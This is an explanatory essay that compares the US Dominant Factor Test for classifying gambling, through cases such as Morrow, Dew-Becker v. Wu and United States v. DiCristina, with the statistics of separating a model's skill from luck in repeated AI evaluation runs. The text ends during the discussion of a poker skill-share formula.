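# The Dominant Factor Test and AI evaluation: telling skill from luck in repeated runs

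## What gambling law and AI evaluation each mean by luck

Most US states use the Dominant Factor Test, also called the predominance test, to decide whether a game is gambling. Nearly every game mixes skill with chance, so courts ask which of the two mainly determines who wins. If it is chance, the law treats the game as a game of chance, and running it for money may be a crime.

People who evaluate AI also need to separate skill from luck. They give a model questions or tasks and report the percentage it gets right, which depends partly on the model's ability and partly on chance features of that test and that run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) warn in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a reported improvement from 31% to 33% on a single run may only reflect a luckier run of an equally good system. Judges and AI evaluators mean somewhat different things by luck, and they separate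 it from skill for different purposes.

### Payment, chance and prize

American courts commonly define a lottery by three elements: consideration, chance and prize. Consideration is something of value that a player gives up to take part, usually money. A scheme is a lottery if and only if it has all three elements, whatever its organiser intended. Kinnaird (2023), in *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling*, argues that courts never meant this definition to cover gambling as a whole. They extended it over time, and many state statutes now apply it, with small variations, to all kinds of gambling.

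Promoters structure their promotions to fall outside the definition. A sweepstakes awards a prize by chance, so the company running it has to drop the entry fee or offer everyone a free way to enter. For contests, the law firm Thompson Coburn tells sponsors to focus on the element of chance instead, starting with whether luck or skill determines the winner.

Payment and prize are sometimes disputed. Courts disagree about what counts as payment when entrants give something other than money, and the UK Gambling Commission declined to treat video-game loot boxes (paid boxes containing random virtual items) as gambling because it saw no real-life value in the items outside the game. Kinnaird finds chance the most consistently problematic of the three elements. Chance is a matter of degree, whereas an entry fee is normally either present or absent. Most of the public would readily call poker and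 sports betting gambling, yet some people make a good living from them. A hole-in-one contest looks like a test of skill, but an organiser can set it up so that luck outweighs skill even for the best golfer in the field.

In *Morrow v. State* (1973), the Alaska Supreme Court considered whether a football card was a lottery ticket. Prosecutors had charged Joseph Morrow with selling a lottery ticket. The buyer of a card picked between three and ten winning teams from a printed list, and a pick counted only if the team won by more than the "point spread" printed beside it. Nobody disputed the payment or the prize. One lower court dismissed the charge because it thought that football predictions rest on skill. Another held that the same card was a lottery ticket as a matter of law. The Alaska Supreme Court adopted the Dominant Factor Test and sent the case back for a trial because it had no evidence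 about how much skill and chance each contributed.

In this legal sense, luck is the part of the result that the players' skill and judgment do not control. The court rules on the game as a type, so whether one week's winner knew a lot about football or picked teams by shirt colour does not settle the case.

### How an evaluation run works

An AI evaluation consists of a model, a set of items (the questions or tasks) and a grader that marks each answer. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 items, each a reported problem in a real piece of software. The model works on each problem as an agent, which means it can read files, run commands and change code in a loop. The grader then runs the software's automated tests. An item counts as solved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. A run is one attempt at the full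 set of items, and its score is the share solved.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes grading by humans, by programs that compare an answer with a key, and by a second language model that follows a written marking scheme. A language model grader can mark the same answer differently on different occasions, which adds some luck to the score.

Most of the randomness comes from how a language model produces text. The model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. If the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the software draws with those probabilities at temperature 1. At any other positive temperature *T*, it raises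 each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

The draws come from a computed sequence of numbers that only looks random. The seed is the number that sets where the sequence starts, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In principle, an evaluator who reuses a seed or sets the temperature to 0 should get the same answers every time.

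In practice, reusing a seed makes answers more consistent but does not guarantee that they match, as Microsoft warns developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government bodies from ten members including the United States and the European Union, notes that outputs vary even at temperature 0 and gives batching as one example of a cause. Companies that serve models process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

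Evaluators of some recent models cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness, so they have to measure the randomness instead. The *Claude Fable 5* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires users to leave the temperature at 1.0 or not set it, and Anthropic tells users of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the setting.

### Three ways luck enters a score

Random output is the most visible source of luck in AI evaluation. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% of the time on another, so it may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. A model's long-run success rate on an item is the item success probability. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of ten items, its expected score is seven, but it will score exactly seven in only about 27% of runs. In the other runs its score will be above or below seven, even though the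 model has not changed.

The choice of questions affects the score even for a model that always gives the same answers. If a model always solves 500 of the 1,000 questions in a pool and never solves the other 500, an examiner who picks ten at random will see a score of seven or more about one time in six. Repeating the same ten questions will not reveal that this score is too high, because the model will solve the same ones again. For this reason, *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A ten-question test can measure benchmark accuracy perfectly and still estimate generalized accuracy poorly.

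The remaining source of luck is guessable answers. On a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, blind guessing yields 25 correct answers on average, which is called the chance baseline. A model that can work out 40 answers and picks at random on the other 60 will average 55, and the score sheet won't show which answers were guessed. Some of this luck repeats across runs. If the model picks option C whenever it can't work out the answer, it will get the same undeserved points every time.

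Luck in an AI evaluation includes more than randomness in the model's output. It covers any result that would have changed with a different sample of tokens or questions, as well as correct answers that didn't come from ability. A football bettor would recognise all of these kinds of luck, but a court can classify a game without separating them.

### Measuring luck with a coin

A coin toss can illustrate the standard statistical terms for the size of such effects. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the mean, or average value, for a fair coin is 0.5 in the long run. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Every toss is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.5, and is in the same units as the thing measured.

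The share of heads in *n* tosses varies less than the result of a single toss. Its variance is the variance of one toss divided by *n*, so for 100 tosses of a fair coin the variance is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, or five percentage points. The standard deviation of an estimate is called its standard error.

Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin 100 times and gets 56 heads. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, here from about 46% to 66%. It is called a 95% interval because, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. A fair coin's 50% is well inside this interval, so 56 heads are weak evidence of bias. With 560 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval narrows to between about 53% and 59%, and a fair coin is no longer a good explanation.

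The same arithmetic applies to an AI test marked pass or fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a large unseen pool and estimates the standard error of a score *s* on *n* items as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 65.5%, the standard error is 0.7 points on 5,000 items and would be 3.7 points on 164 items, the length of the programming test HumanEval.

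The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Reading tests include many questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage loses several points at once. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gives.

Variance also explains why lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove luck. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's success probabilities, at temperature 1, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance of a single mark is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between items and 1/6 from random output. At temperature 0, every item with a probability above one half becomes a certain success and every other item a certain failure. This removes the random part but triples the part due to differences between items to 1/4, so the total is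 unchanged. Averaging six answers per item cuts the total variance by five-ninths at temperature 1, but has no effect at temperature 0 because every answer to an item is the same.

### What people use a score to claim

How much luck matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. To show only that a model can do a task at all, one success may be enough if the answer couldn't plausibly be reached by accident, as with a long program that passes a strict set of tests. One correct letter on a multiple-choice question is very weak evidence. Failure is also inconclusive. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task itself is most often broken.

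Showing that a model does a task reliably takes repeated attempts. Consider two models that each average 70 out of 100. The steady model always solves the same 70 items and never the other 30, while the erratic model has a 70% chance on every item. Over five runs, the erratic model solves nearly all 100 items at least once, but only about 17 all five times. It looks far stronger than the steady model to someone asking whether it can solve an item at all, but far weaker to someone who needs it to succeed every time. Evaluators call the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k, and the probability that all *k* attempts succeed pass^k.

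Real models show milder versions of this contrast. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and more of the variation lay between questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says this difference matters a good deal in practice, because an engineer can work on a fixed and identifiable set of failures but cannot do much about failures that turn up somewhere new each time. It also cautions that a single successful run may be luck.

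Leaderboards encourage the claim that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap between their scores can mislead. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares their answers item by item. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 items, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on the 164 items of HumanEval, but the interval runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon, so only the smaller gap is good evidence that one model is better. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring places were not statistically significant.

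The Dominant Factor Test was made to classify games and gives each one a single label, while an AI evaluator wants to know about a particular model, and sometimes about a particular success. Whether the test can tell if an AI's success was earned, in the sense that the model's ability produced it, depends largely on whether a task has a fixed split between skill and chance. Coin tosses give some reason to doubt that it does, since 56% heads is unremarkable after 100 tosses but strong evidence of bias after 1,000 with the same coin.

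## How courts decide whether skill or chance dominates

When the Alaska Supreme Court considered Joseph Morrow's football card in 1973, American courts generally used one of two rules to decide whether a prize scheme depended on chance. Under the pure chance rule, a scheme is a lottery only if the player's judgment plays no part in winning the prize. Most states already followed the other rule, the dominant factor rule (also called the Dominant Factor Test), and Alaska joined them.

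The court worried mainly that promoters would get around the pure chance rule by adding a small element of skill to what was otherwise a lottery, which would make many guessing contests legal. The judges also feared that promoters would conceal the gambling so well that "ignorant and unwary persons" would enter before they understood what they were playing.

### The four requirements in *Morrow*

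The court listed four requirements for a game in which skill predominates, including that players have a real possibility of exercising skill and enough information to form an educated judgment. It said that without skill, winning must be "absolutely impossible". Hardly any game would pass if judges took that phrase literally. For example, if the point spreads make every football game an even bet, a buyer who picks three teams at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

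Players must also have the skill. If a contest is aimed at the general public, the average person must have it, though not everyone needs to and some players may have more of it than others. A specialised skill that only a few people have does not qualify. The Alaska judges relied on a 1937 Missouri case, in which the court asked whether the general public, "not experts", could solve the problems. A puzzle that a mathematician could solve but ordinary entrants could only guess at would therefore be a game of chance.

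Skill must control the final result, not just one stage of the scheme. A contest would fail if entrants solved puzzles and the organiser then drew the winner at random from the correct entries. The court went further, again quoting the Missouri case, and said that a scheme is a lottery if chance enters even a lesser part of the problems and so "proximately influences the final result". That statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which tolerates chance as long as it does not dominate. As a result, prosecutors can quote *Morrow* to argue that even a little luck is too much, and the defence can quote it too.

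Finally, players must know the standard of skill used to judge them, that standard must govern the result, and the organiser must determine the winners objectively. This requirement is more about honest dealing than luck. An essay competition with secret marking criteria could fail it even if the best essay won.

The court gave no percentage and no procedure for finding one. It held that the trier of fact, the judge or jury that hears the evidence, decides the balance between skill and chance. The state has to show that chance predominates, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

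### Classifying the game, not the player

Courts decide whether a type of game is one of skill or chance. Justice Karmeier, dissenting in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020), quoted the usual formula from a 1953 North Carolina case, which is that the character of the game matters, "not the skill or want of skill of the player". Chess is therefore still a game of skill when a novice moves the pieces at random.

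A gifted player does not turn a game of chance into a game of skill. Kinnaird describes *People v. Turner* (1995), in which a New York criminal court considered the shell game. An operator hides a ball under one of three shells, moves the shells around quickly and takes bets on where the ball is. The court accepted that a talented spectator might occasionally follow the ball, but it held that this did not remove the element of chance, just as card counting does not remove it from blackjack. It also noted that spectators would improve their odds by ignoring the shuffling and picking at random.

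Classifying games this way is practical because an operator needs to know whether a business is legal before customers arrive, and the answer can't change with each customer's ability.

A court still has to assume something about who is playing. Statisticians measure skill by comparing players, so their results depend on which players they include in the comparison group. *Morrow* in effect fixes that group as the general class of participants. Even with the group settled, a court can reach very different answers depending on how it looks at the game, as hole-in-one contests show. Kinnaird cites an estimate from *Golf Digest* that the odds against a hole-in-one are 48,000 to 1 for an average player, 20,000 to 1 for a good one and 14,000 to 1 for an elite professional. Skill has a large effect, more than tripling the chance of success, but even the professional misses virtually every time,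 so luck decides nearly everything about a single shot. Courts in Nevada and Pennsylvania have treated these contests as games of skill, though a dissenting Pennsylvania judge thought that a professional's hole-in-one had more in common with an act of God.

### Backgammon under four tests

Most states that reject the dominant factor rule use a stricter test. Under the material element test, a game is a game of chance if chance has more than an incidental effect on the result, even when skill is dominant. Under the any chance test, even the smallest element of chance is enough.

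In backgammon, for example, players race their pieces around a board. The dice determine how far they can move, but the players choose which pieces to move. Suppose expert witnesses persuade a court that skill accounts for 70% of who wins, or alternatively 40% (both figures are invented).

| Test | What the court asks | If skill is 70% | If skill is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | Is the result entirely a matter of chance? | Not a game of chance | Not a game of chance |
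| Dominant factor | Does chance outweigh skill? | Not a game of chance | Game of chance |
| Material element | Does chance have more than an incidental effect? | Game of chance | Game of chance |
| Any chance | Does chance have any effect? | Game of chance | Game of chance |

The exact shares of skill and chance matter only under the dominant factor rule. In 1982, a New Jersey court applied the material element test to backgammon and held that the game was gambling because the dice were "a decidedly material element", as Harwood recounts in *Better Good Than Lucky* (2024), a law review article on poker. The court did not need to estimate the shares. A Texas appeals court went further in a 1993 case about coin-pusher machines, reasoning that a machine could be a gambling device even if the proportion of skill to chance was 99 to 1.

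In practice the tests overlap. An Alabama appeals court held in 2002 that chance predominates whenever it "meaningfully alters the outcome", which amounts to the material element test. Kinnaird doubts that even the "any chance" states apply their test literally, because even chess involves some chance. Players often draw lots for the white pieces, and White moves first. The labels given to states are also unreliable. Harwood cites a 2009 survey that listed Alaska and New York as material element states, although courts in both also rely heavily on the dominant factor rule.

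### Daily fantasy sports in Illinois

In daily fantasy sports, contestants pick a line-up of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform that day. On 1 April 2016, Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to enter a one-on-one fantasy basketball contest on the FanDuel website. The winner would get $200 and FanDuel would keep $18. Wu won by 221.1 points to 96.3. Dew-Becker then sued under an Illinois law that lets a person who loses $50 or more by gambling recover it from the winner.

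The lower courts rejected the claim because the two players had dealt through a website rather than directly with each other. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed with that reasoning but still ruled for Wu, because it held that the contest was not gambling. Illinois exempts genuine contests of skill, and the court had never chosen a test for identifying them. It called the any chance test "essentially no test at all", since luck affects even chess when an opponent falls ill. It found that the material element test depended too much on a judge's personal view of what is material. It said the predominant factor test would give more consistent results.

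The majority then applied the test, relying on three peer-reviewed studies of fantasy sports, including one that found skill to be always dominant in one-on-one basketball contests. It also pointed out that skilled players win so much that newcomers hesitate to join, which is a commercial problem for the websites. This hesitation is useful evidence that the same people keep winning, because newcomers to a game of pure chance would have no reason to fear better players, but it does not show that skill accounts for more than half of any particular result.

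Karmeier objected first to how the studies had entered the case. Neither party had put them in evidence or cited them in a brief, so nobody had cross-examined their authors, and the majority had not examined their methods. This objection has force even if the studies are right. The Alaska court had sent Morrow's case back for trial because it lacked evidence on the point, whereas the Illinois majority found its own evidence.

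The deeper disagreement was about what "predominate" means. The majority read it quantitatively, comparing how much skill and chance each contribute to the result. Karmeier read it qualitatively, as he said most states that use the test do, so that a court asks whether players can use their skill to overcome chance and control the result. He compared a runner with someone who bets on the race. The runner can train for bad weather or speed up to make up lost time, but the bettor can only watch. A fantasy contestant is in the bettor's position once the games begin, so Karmeier considered the contest a game of chance, however good the research behind the line-up.

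Karmeier also argued that statistics from many rounds can show at most that skill matters across the whole scheme, and cannot separate the effects of skill and chance in a single contest. He added that if such statistics were enough, the majority had in effect legalised poker in Illinois, where courts had treated it as a game of chance.

The qualitative reading makes it harder to evade the law by disguising a game of chance as one of skill, but it puts great weight on when a player acts. A golfer also cannot steer the ball once it is in the air, though Karmeier would presumably answer that the golfer normally gets another shot, while the fantasy contestant has no later chance to recover from bad luck. That would make the number of chances to respond the crucial fact about a game, and counting who wins most often does not measure it.

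### Fantasy sports and the New York constitution

New York's constitution has prohibited most gambling since 1894. In 2016 the state legislature authorised fantasy sports after finding that they were games of skill, and opponents sued to strike the law down. Two lower courts sided with the opponents, using a definition from New York's criminal code under which a contest is one of chance if the outcome depends on chance "in a material degree". They reasoned that contestants do not control the athletes.

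In *White v. Cuomo* (2022), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed that result. The majority held that the lower courts had used the wrong test, because the criminal definition dates from 1965 and the judges had to work out what "gambling" meant to the people who adopted the constitutional ban in 1894. The majority turned to a 1904 case about a competition to guess how many cigars the government would tax in a given month. The court in that case had asked which element dominated the result and found that it was plainly chance.

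The New York Court of Appeals applied the dominating element test and upheld the fantasy sports law. The legislature had seen studies in which skilled players did significantly better than others, and line-ups chosen by skilled people beat randomly generated ones more than 80% of the time. The 80% figure is good evidence that choosing carefully helps. But random line-ups are weak opposition, so the figure is little help in judging how much luck decides a contest between two people who both know basketball.

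In *Morrow*, the state had to show that chance predominates. In New York, the law's challengers had to prove the statute unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt, and the court would accept the legislature's view of any fairly debatable fact. Their evidence consisted of the attorney general's earlier allegations against fantasy operators and a *New York Times* crossword that described fantasy sports as involving bets. The decision therefore establishes that the legislature had good grounds for its finding, but a court weighing the evidence afresh might have reached a different one.

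Courthouse News reported that the judges split 4–3 after hearing the case twice in six months. Judge Wilson's dissent rejected weighing skill against chance. Wilson argued that everyone knows betting on how many touchdowns a player will score is gambling, and that combining several such bets into a points total does not change that. The majority replied that Wilson's approach left judges with no definition. It also warned card players that the amount of skill would not settle the matter when a game incorporates bets or wagers.

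### Poker, hand by hand

Courts have found poker harder to classify than fantasy sports. The cards are random, but players decide whether to bet or fold, and they can win with the worse hand by bluffing. In *Commonwealth v. Dent* (2010), a Pennsylvania trial judge found that skill predominates in Texas Hold'em poker and dismissed gambling charges. The state's Superior Court overturned the dismissal. It agreed that skill can determine the outcome of a poker game, but held that chance still predominates because players remain "subject to defeat at the turn of the cards".

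By that standard, no card game could ever qualify as a game of skill, however strong the evidence, because the deal is always random. The court also relied on an earlier Pennsylvania decision about video poker machines. Harwood points out that it passed over an inconvenient distinction in that decision between the machines and poker against human opponents, where bluffing and folding can decide who wins.

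A North Carolina appeals court had reasoned in a similar way in *Joker Club v. Hardin* (2007). Two professional players, a tournament consultant and a casino manager testified that poker is a game of skill. A state officer replied that he had once watched a televised hand with a 91% chance of winning lose to one with a 9% chance. A 9% hand should win about one time in eleven, so his example showed only that upsets happen. According to the court, all the witnesses seemed to agree that chance may predominate in a single hand and that the best players would probably collect the most chips over a long game. The court still ruled that poker is a game of chance. It explained that winning at bowling or billiards is within the players' control, whereas a poker player cannot turn a deuce into an ace, however skilled.

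The South Carolina Supreme Court took a different approach in *Town of Mount Pleasant v. Chimento* (2012), which concerned a game of Texas Hold'em in a private house. The trial judge had found that skill predominates in the game. The justices held that this made no difference under the state's gaming statute, which depended on whether people had bet money on the outcome, and they reinstated the players' convictions. Under this approach, courts don't have to measure skill against chance, but they treat a bet on a game of pure skill the same way as a bet on dice.

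### Pennsylvania's skill-game machines

The largest recent dispute about the test, over coin-operated "skill games" in Pennsylvania, ended without a ruling on how much skill the games involve. By 2026, an estimated 70,000 of the machines stood in the state's bars, petrol stations and corner shops. They look like slot machines, but their makers say an experienced player can win consistently. Lower courts had accepted that the machines were games of skill and concluded that the state's rules for slot machines did not apply to them.

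On 15 June 2026 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed those decisions. *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.'s gambling law* (Caruso, Meyer and White) reports that the justices found the machines to be slot machines "several times over", under both the definition in state law and the ordinary English meaning. Any minor element of skill in the games was irrelevant. Proving that skill affects the result does not help an operator once a legislature has defined that type of device as gambling.

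The court barred enforcement for 120 days to give legislators time to act, but they did not. The stay ended at midnight on 14 October, and venues began to shut the machines down. According to WPXI's *Skill games are now illegal in Pennsylvania* (2026), only licensed casinos and qualifying truck stops may now operate them. Pace-O-Matic, a leading developer of the games, had planned to disable its machines and leave them in place, but Tupikova (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania Police Say Switched-Off Skill Games Can Still Be Seized* that the state police ruled this out.

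Both parties broadly favoured legalising and taxing the games but could not agree on a bill. Casino operators wanted a tax rate of around 50%, similar to the rate for slot machines, and the skill-game industry argued that this would put it out of business. No bill to regulate the games had received a vote during the session as of 22 October, according to Caruso, Huangpu and White (2026), in *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*.

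### A bad test, or a good test badly applied

Kinnaird blames the Dominant Factor Test itself for these inconsistent results. Chance can enter a game in several ways. Dice and shuffled cards are random. Players may have to choose without knowing what their opponents have chosen. The usual participants may lack the skill to influence the result, even if an expert could. Bad luck may defeat the better player in one round, although that player would win over many rounds. Courts rarely explain which of these they count as chance, and Kinnaird finds that they sometimes switch between them within a single opinion. In 1975, the Nebraska Supreme Court even upheld a ruling that chess and checkers are games of chance.

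Kinnaird also argues that a perfect measurement of chance would not identify gambling. Michael Jordan has bet on golf matches against the professional Rickie Fowler, and anyone would call that gambling. Few people would call it gambling when a young professional pays $1,400 to enter a tournament with an $8,000 prize. The game is golf in both cases, so the balance of skill and chance can't explain the difference.

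Kinnaird thinks the wider legal definition is also easy to evade, because courts examine payment, chance and prize separately. The company Upside Games, for example, has offered cash prizes for predicting football results. This looks like sports betting, but entry is free, so a court would probably find no payment. *Morrow* adopted the dominant factor rule to stop promoters from disguising lotteries, but they can still design games to avoid it.

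Kinnaird would replace the current definition with an updated version of the gambling instinct test, which some courts used in the early twentieth century. A court would ask whether a contract depends on an uncertain event, and whether the prospect of a disproportionately large return induced the player to pay. This shifts the focus from how the game works to why people play it. Harwood considers the original version of the test highly subjective and paternalistic.

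Harwood draws nearly the opposite lesson from the poker cases. Harwood argues that the Dominant Factor Test is the best one available, but that courts distort it by applying it qualitatively, when its name implies a comparison of quantities, and by judging poker one hand at a time. In Harwood's view, a game that is 51% skill should be legal. Almost any activity looks like luck in small enough pieces, which is why investors judge a portfolio rather than one trade and sports leagues play a whole season. A single poker hand is especially misleading because good players deliberately fold most of their hands to do better over the long run. Harwood holds up *United States v. DiCristina* (2012) as a model. In that case, a federal judge called poker a game of skill after considering statistics from repeated hands, although an appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

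Harwood's argument against judging poker by a single hand is persuasive, since a court that does so excludes much of the skill it is supposed to weigh. The 51% threshold is harder to defend. Harwood concedes that nobody can put an exact percentage on the influence of skill in poker, but still maintains that the evidence clears the threshold over a long enough series of hands. The conclusion then depends on the length of the series, which neither the *Morrow* requirements nor the word "dominant" specifies. Kinnaird raises the same difficulty about golf, asking whether a court should look at the best of three rounds or the best of five if chance matters in one round but not over a whole tour.

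In tournament poker, the obvious thing to judge is the whole tournament, because players pay one entry fee, their chips have no cash value, and they can win a prize only by lasting through many hands. The choice is less clear in a cash game, where a player can win one large pot and go home.

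## United States v. DiCristina: repeated poker hands as evidence of skill

Lawrence DiCristina and two partners ran a club for poker cash games in the back room of a Staten Island warehouse. In *United States v. Dicristina*, Judge Weinstein (2012) described two tables, free food and drink to keep people playing, and a 5% cut of each pot for the house, known as the rake. Federal prosecutors charged DiCristina under the Illegal Gambling Business Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to attack the income of organised crime, though nobody suggested that he had any link to the Mafia.

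DiCristina argued that the Act covers only games in which chance predominates. He called Randal Heeb, an economist and statistician who also plays in national poker tournaments, to show that poker is not such a game. Weinstein treated whether the Act covers poker as a question of law for the judge, so the jury did not hear Heeb's testimony. It convicted DiCristina. Weinstein then held another hearing, at which Heeb and the government's expert, the econometrician David DeRosa, argued over what a very large number of poker hands can prove. DeRosa had no experience of poker and had not received Heeb's data, so he criticised Heeb's reasoning without analysing the hands himself.

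### Three analyses of 415 million hands

In Texas Hold'em, the game at DiCristina's club, each player receives two private cards and combines them with up to five cards that the dealer turns face up for everyone. A hand has four rounds of betting. A player wins the pot by holding the best hand at the end, or by betting until everyone else folds. In the no-limit version, players may bet all their chips at any time. A $1/$2 game is named for its compulsory opening bets, $1 from one player and $2 from another.

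Heeb obtained records of 415 million no-limit hands from PokerStars, covering April 2010 to March 2011, and checked them against records from a company that tracks online games. Unlike earlier researchers, he had data on the players' private cards, so he could compare what different people did with the same cards.

He looked, for example, at a king and a nine of different suits, a hand that weak players tend to overvalue. He ranked players by how well they did with all their other hands and split them at the median. In the $1/$2 game, the better half lost an average of 42 cents each time they held king-nine, and the worse half lost 97 cents. Good luck with other hands can't improve a player's results with king-nine, so the difference must come from something about the players that persists from hand to hand.

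Because this comparison holds the starting cards fixed, it is good evidence that skill matters, but it can't show that skill matters more than the cards. Heeb accepted that the cards matter more than skill in a single hand.

He then divided the data at random into two groups. On the first group he used regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others, to relate players' winnings to 240 statistics about how they played. He likened these statistics to a baseball batter's habits, such as how often the batter swings at the first pitch. He used the resulting skill index to predict winnings in the second group, and players with higher predicted skill did win more, or lose less, on average. Testing the index on a separate group was essential because a regression with 240 statistics can find a formula that appears to explain even coin tosses but fails on new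 ones.

Finally, Heeb split the players in the second group at the median of predicted skill and simulated contests between the two halves. In the $1/$2 game, the player from the better half was ahead 76% of the time after 240 hands, 90% after 881 hands and 95% after 1,399. In a $0.50/$1 game, it took 901 hands to reach 90% and 1,464 to reach 95%. A live table plays about 30 hands an hour, so 240 hands take about eight hours and 881 take about 30 hours, roughly the playing time of a standard three-day tournament. These percentages are the share of simulated contests in which the better player was ahead at that point, although Heeb called them levels of confidence.

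### Winners picked after the fact

Heeb had also shown the court a chart of the ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers at $5/$10 tables. Over the year, the winners' totals rose almost continuously and the losers' totals fell. DeRosa answered with a simulation equivalent to 1,000 players each tossing a fair coin 100,000 times, with the same amount at stake on every toss. His chart of the ten best and ten worst results looked much like Heeb's.

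If each toss wins or loses $1, a player's total after 100,000 tosses has a standard deviation of √100,000, or about $316. The ten luckiest of 1,000 players will finish about $840 ahead on average. Their totals will also tend to rise throughout, because DeRosa chose them for ending high. An AI developer who runs a model several times and reports only the best run makes the same kind of selection.

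Heeb conceded that coin tosses could produce such a chart, so he identified the winners and losers first and then followed the same people through new hands. In general, the poker winners kept winning and the losers kept losing, but the coin-tossers showed no such pattern.

Results from new hands answer DeRosa's objection because players can't be selected for luck they haven't had yet. Suppose a player's result in one period is a lasting ability *a* plus luck *e*₁, and the result in the next period is *a* plus new luck *e*₂. The top ten in the first period will tend to have a high *a*, a high *e*₁, or both, but only *a* carries over. Coin-tossers all have the same *a*, so the previous top ten can expect to break even, and the probability that all ten finish ahead again is about one in a thousand. In a game that involves skill, the previous winners will usually beat the average again, but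 by less than before, because luck helped put them in the top ten.

The same model can also be used to measure skill. If luck in each period is independent of ability and of luck in the other period, the covariance between players' results in the two periods (a measure of how much the results rise and fall together) equals the variance of ability, *a*. This is zero when everyone has the same ability.

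The government pointed out that persistence in Heeb's test was far from perfect. In the new hands, one of the bottom ten earned more than three of the top ten, and the least successful of the top ten lost more than at least four of the bottom ten. The government concluded that chance is material to poker, which Heeb had never denied. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) later found persistent winners and losers in another large set of online games. Persistence is strong evidence that a game involves skill, but it can be clear even when luck decides most of each result.

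### Skilled players who lose money

DeRosa then objected that people play poker to make money, so losing less than someone else doesn't count as success. He estimated from Heeb's report that probably 95% of online players lose. But Heeb found that 28% of players in the $5/$10 game made a profit over the year, and that 37% would have done so without the rake. Even then, Heeb explained, losers would outnumber winners because the best players take a disproportionately large share of the money.

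Weinstein sided with Heeb. Most entrants in a chess tournament pay a fee and win no prize, but that doesn't make chess a game of luck. The rake doesn't make poker one either. If a chess club took a large enough cut of every stake, all its members would lose money, but chess would require just as much skill.

DeRosa was nonetheless right that a player who was "ahead" in Heeb's simulated contests had only done better than a weaker player, and may still have lost money. On DeRosa's reading of the $5/$10 results, even players at the 90th percentile of skill lost money on average. If such a player makes a profit in one evening, luck is the main reason.

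Heeb conceded that only 10% to 20% of the players in a typical game are good enough to win consistently. In *Poker*, a law student's commentary published a month after the ruling, Dondero considers this damaging because the Dominant Factor Test concerns what an average player can do. *Morrow* did set that requirement for contests open to the public, but Heeb's comparison of the better half of players with the worse half includes ordinary players, and skill affects how much they lose. Whether this satisfies *Morrow* depends on whether players must have enough skill to make a profit or only enough to improve their results.

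DeRosa also questioned Heeb's decision to put people who played very few hands in the lowest skill group when he compared how people played the same cards. A good player who quit after unlucky early losses would then count as unskilled, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. Heeb replied that in his experience people who leave quickly are almost always weak players, and that his method gave little weight to anyone with few hands. The weighting limits the problem, but checking for it would have been better than relying on his experience.

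### From a lead to a skill share

None of these results is yet a percentage of skill, which is what a comparison with chance seems to require. To produce one, Heeb imagined that each contest is decided either entirely by skill or entirely by chance. Let *S* be the proportion that skill decides. In those contests the better player always wins. In the remaining 1 − *S*, each player wins half the time. The better player's overall probability of winning is therefore

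P(win) = *S* × 1 + (1 − *S*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*S*.

Rearranging gives *S* = 2 × P(win) − 1. The skill share is zero if the better player wins half the time and 100% if the better player always wins. Skill and chance are equal when the better player wins 75% of the time. On this scale, Heeb's 76% after 240 hands becomes a skill share of 52%, his 90% after 881 becomes 80%, and his 95% after 1,399 becomes 90%.

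The algebra is correct, and the government disputed Heeb's conclusions but not his calculations. The assumption is the weak point, because the cards and the players' decisions combine to produce the result of a real contest, and neither decides it alone. Heeb's *S* is best understood as a rescaled winning percentage.

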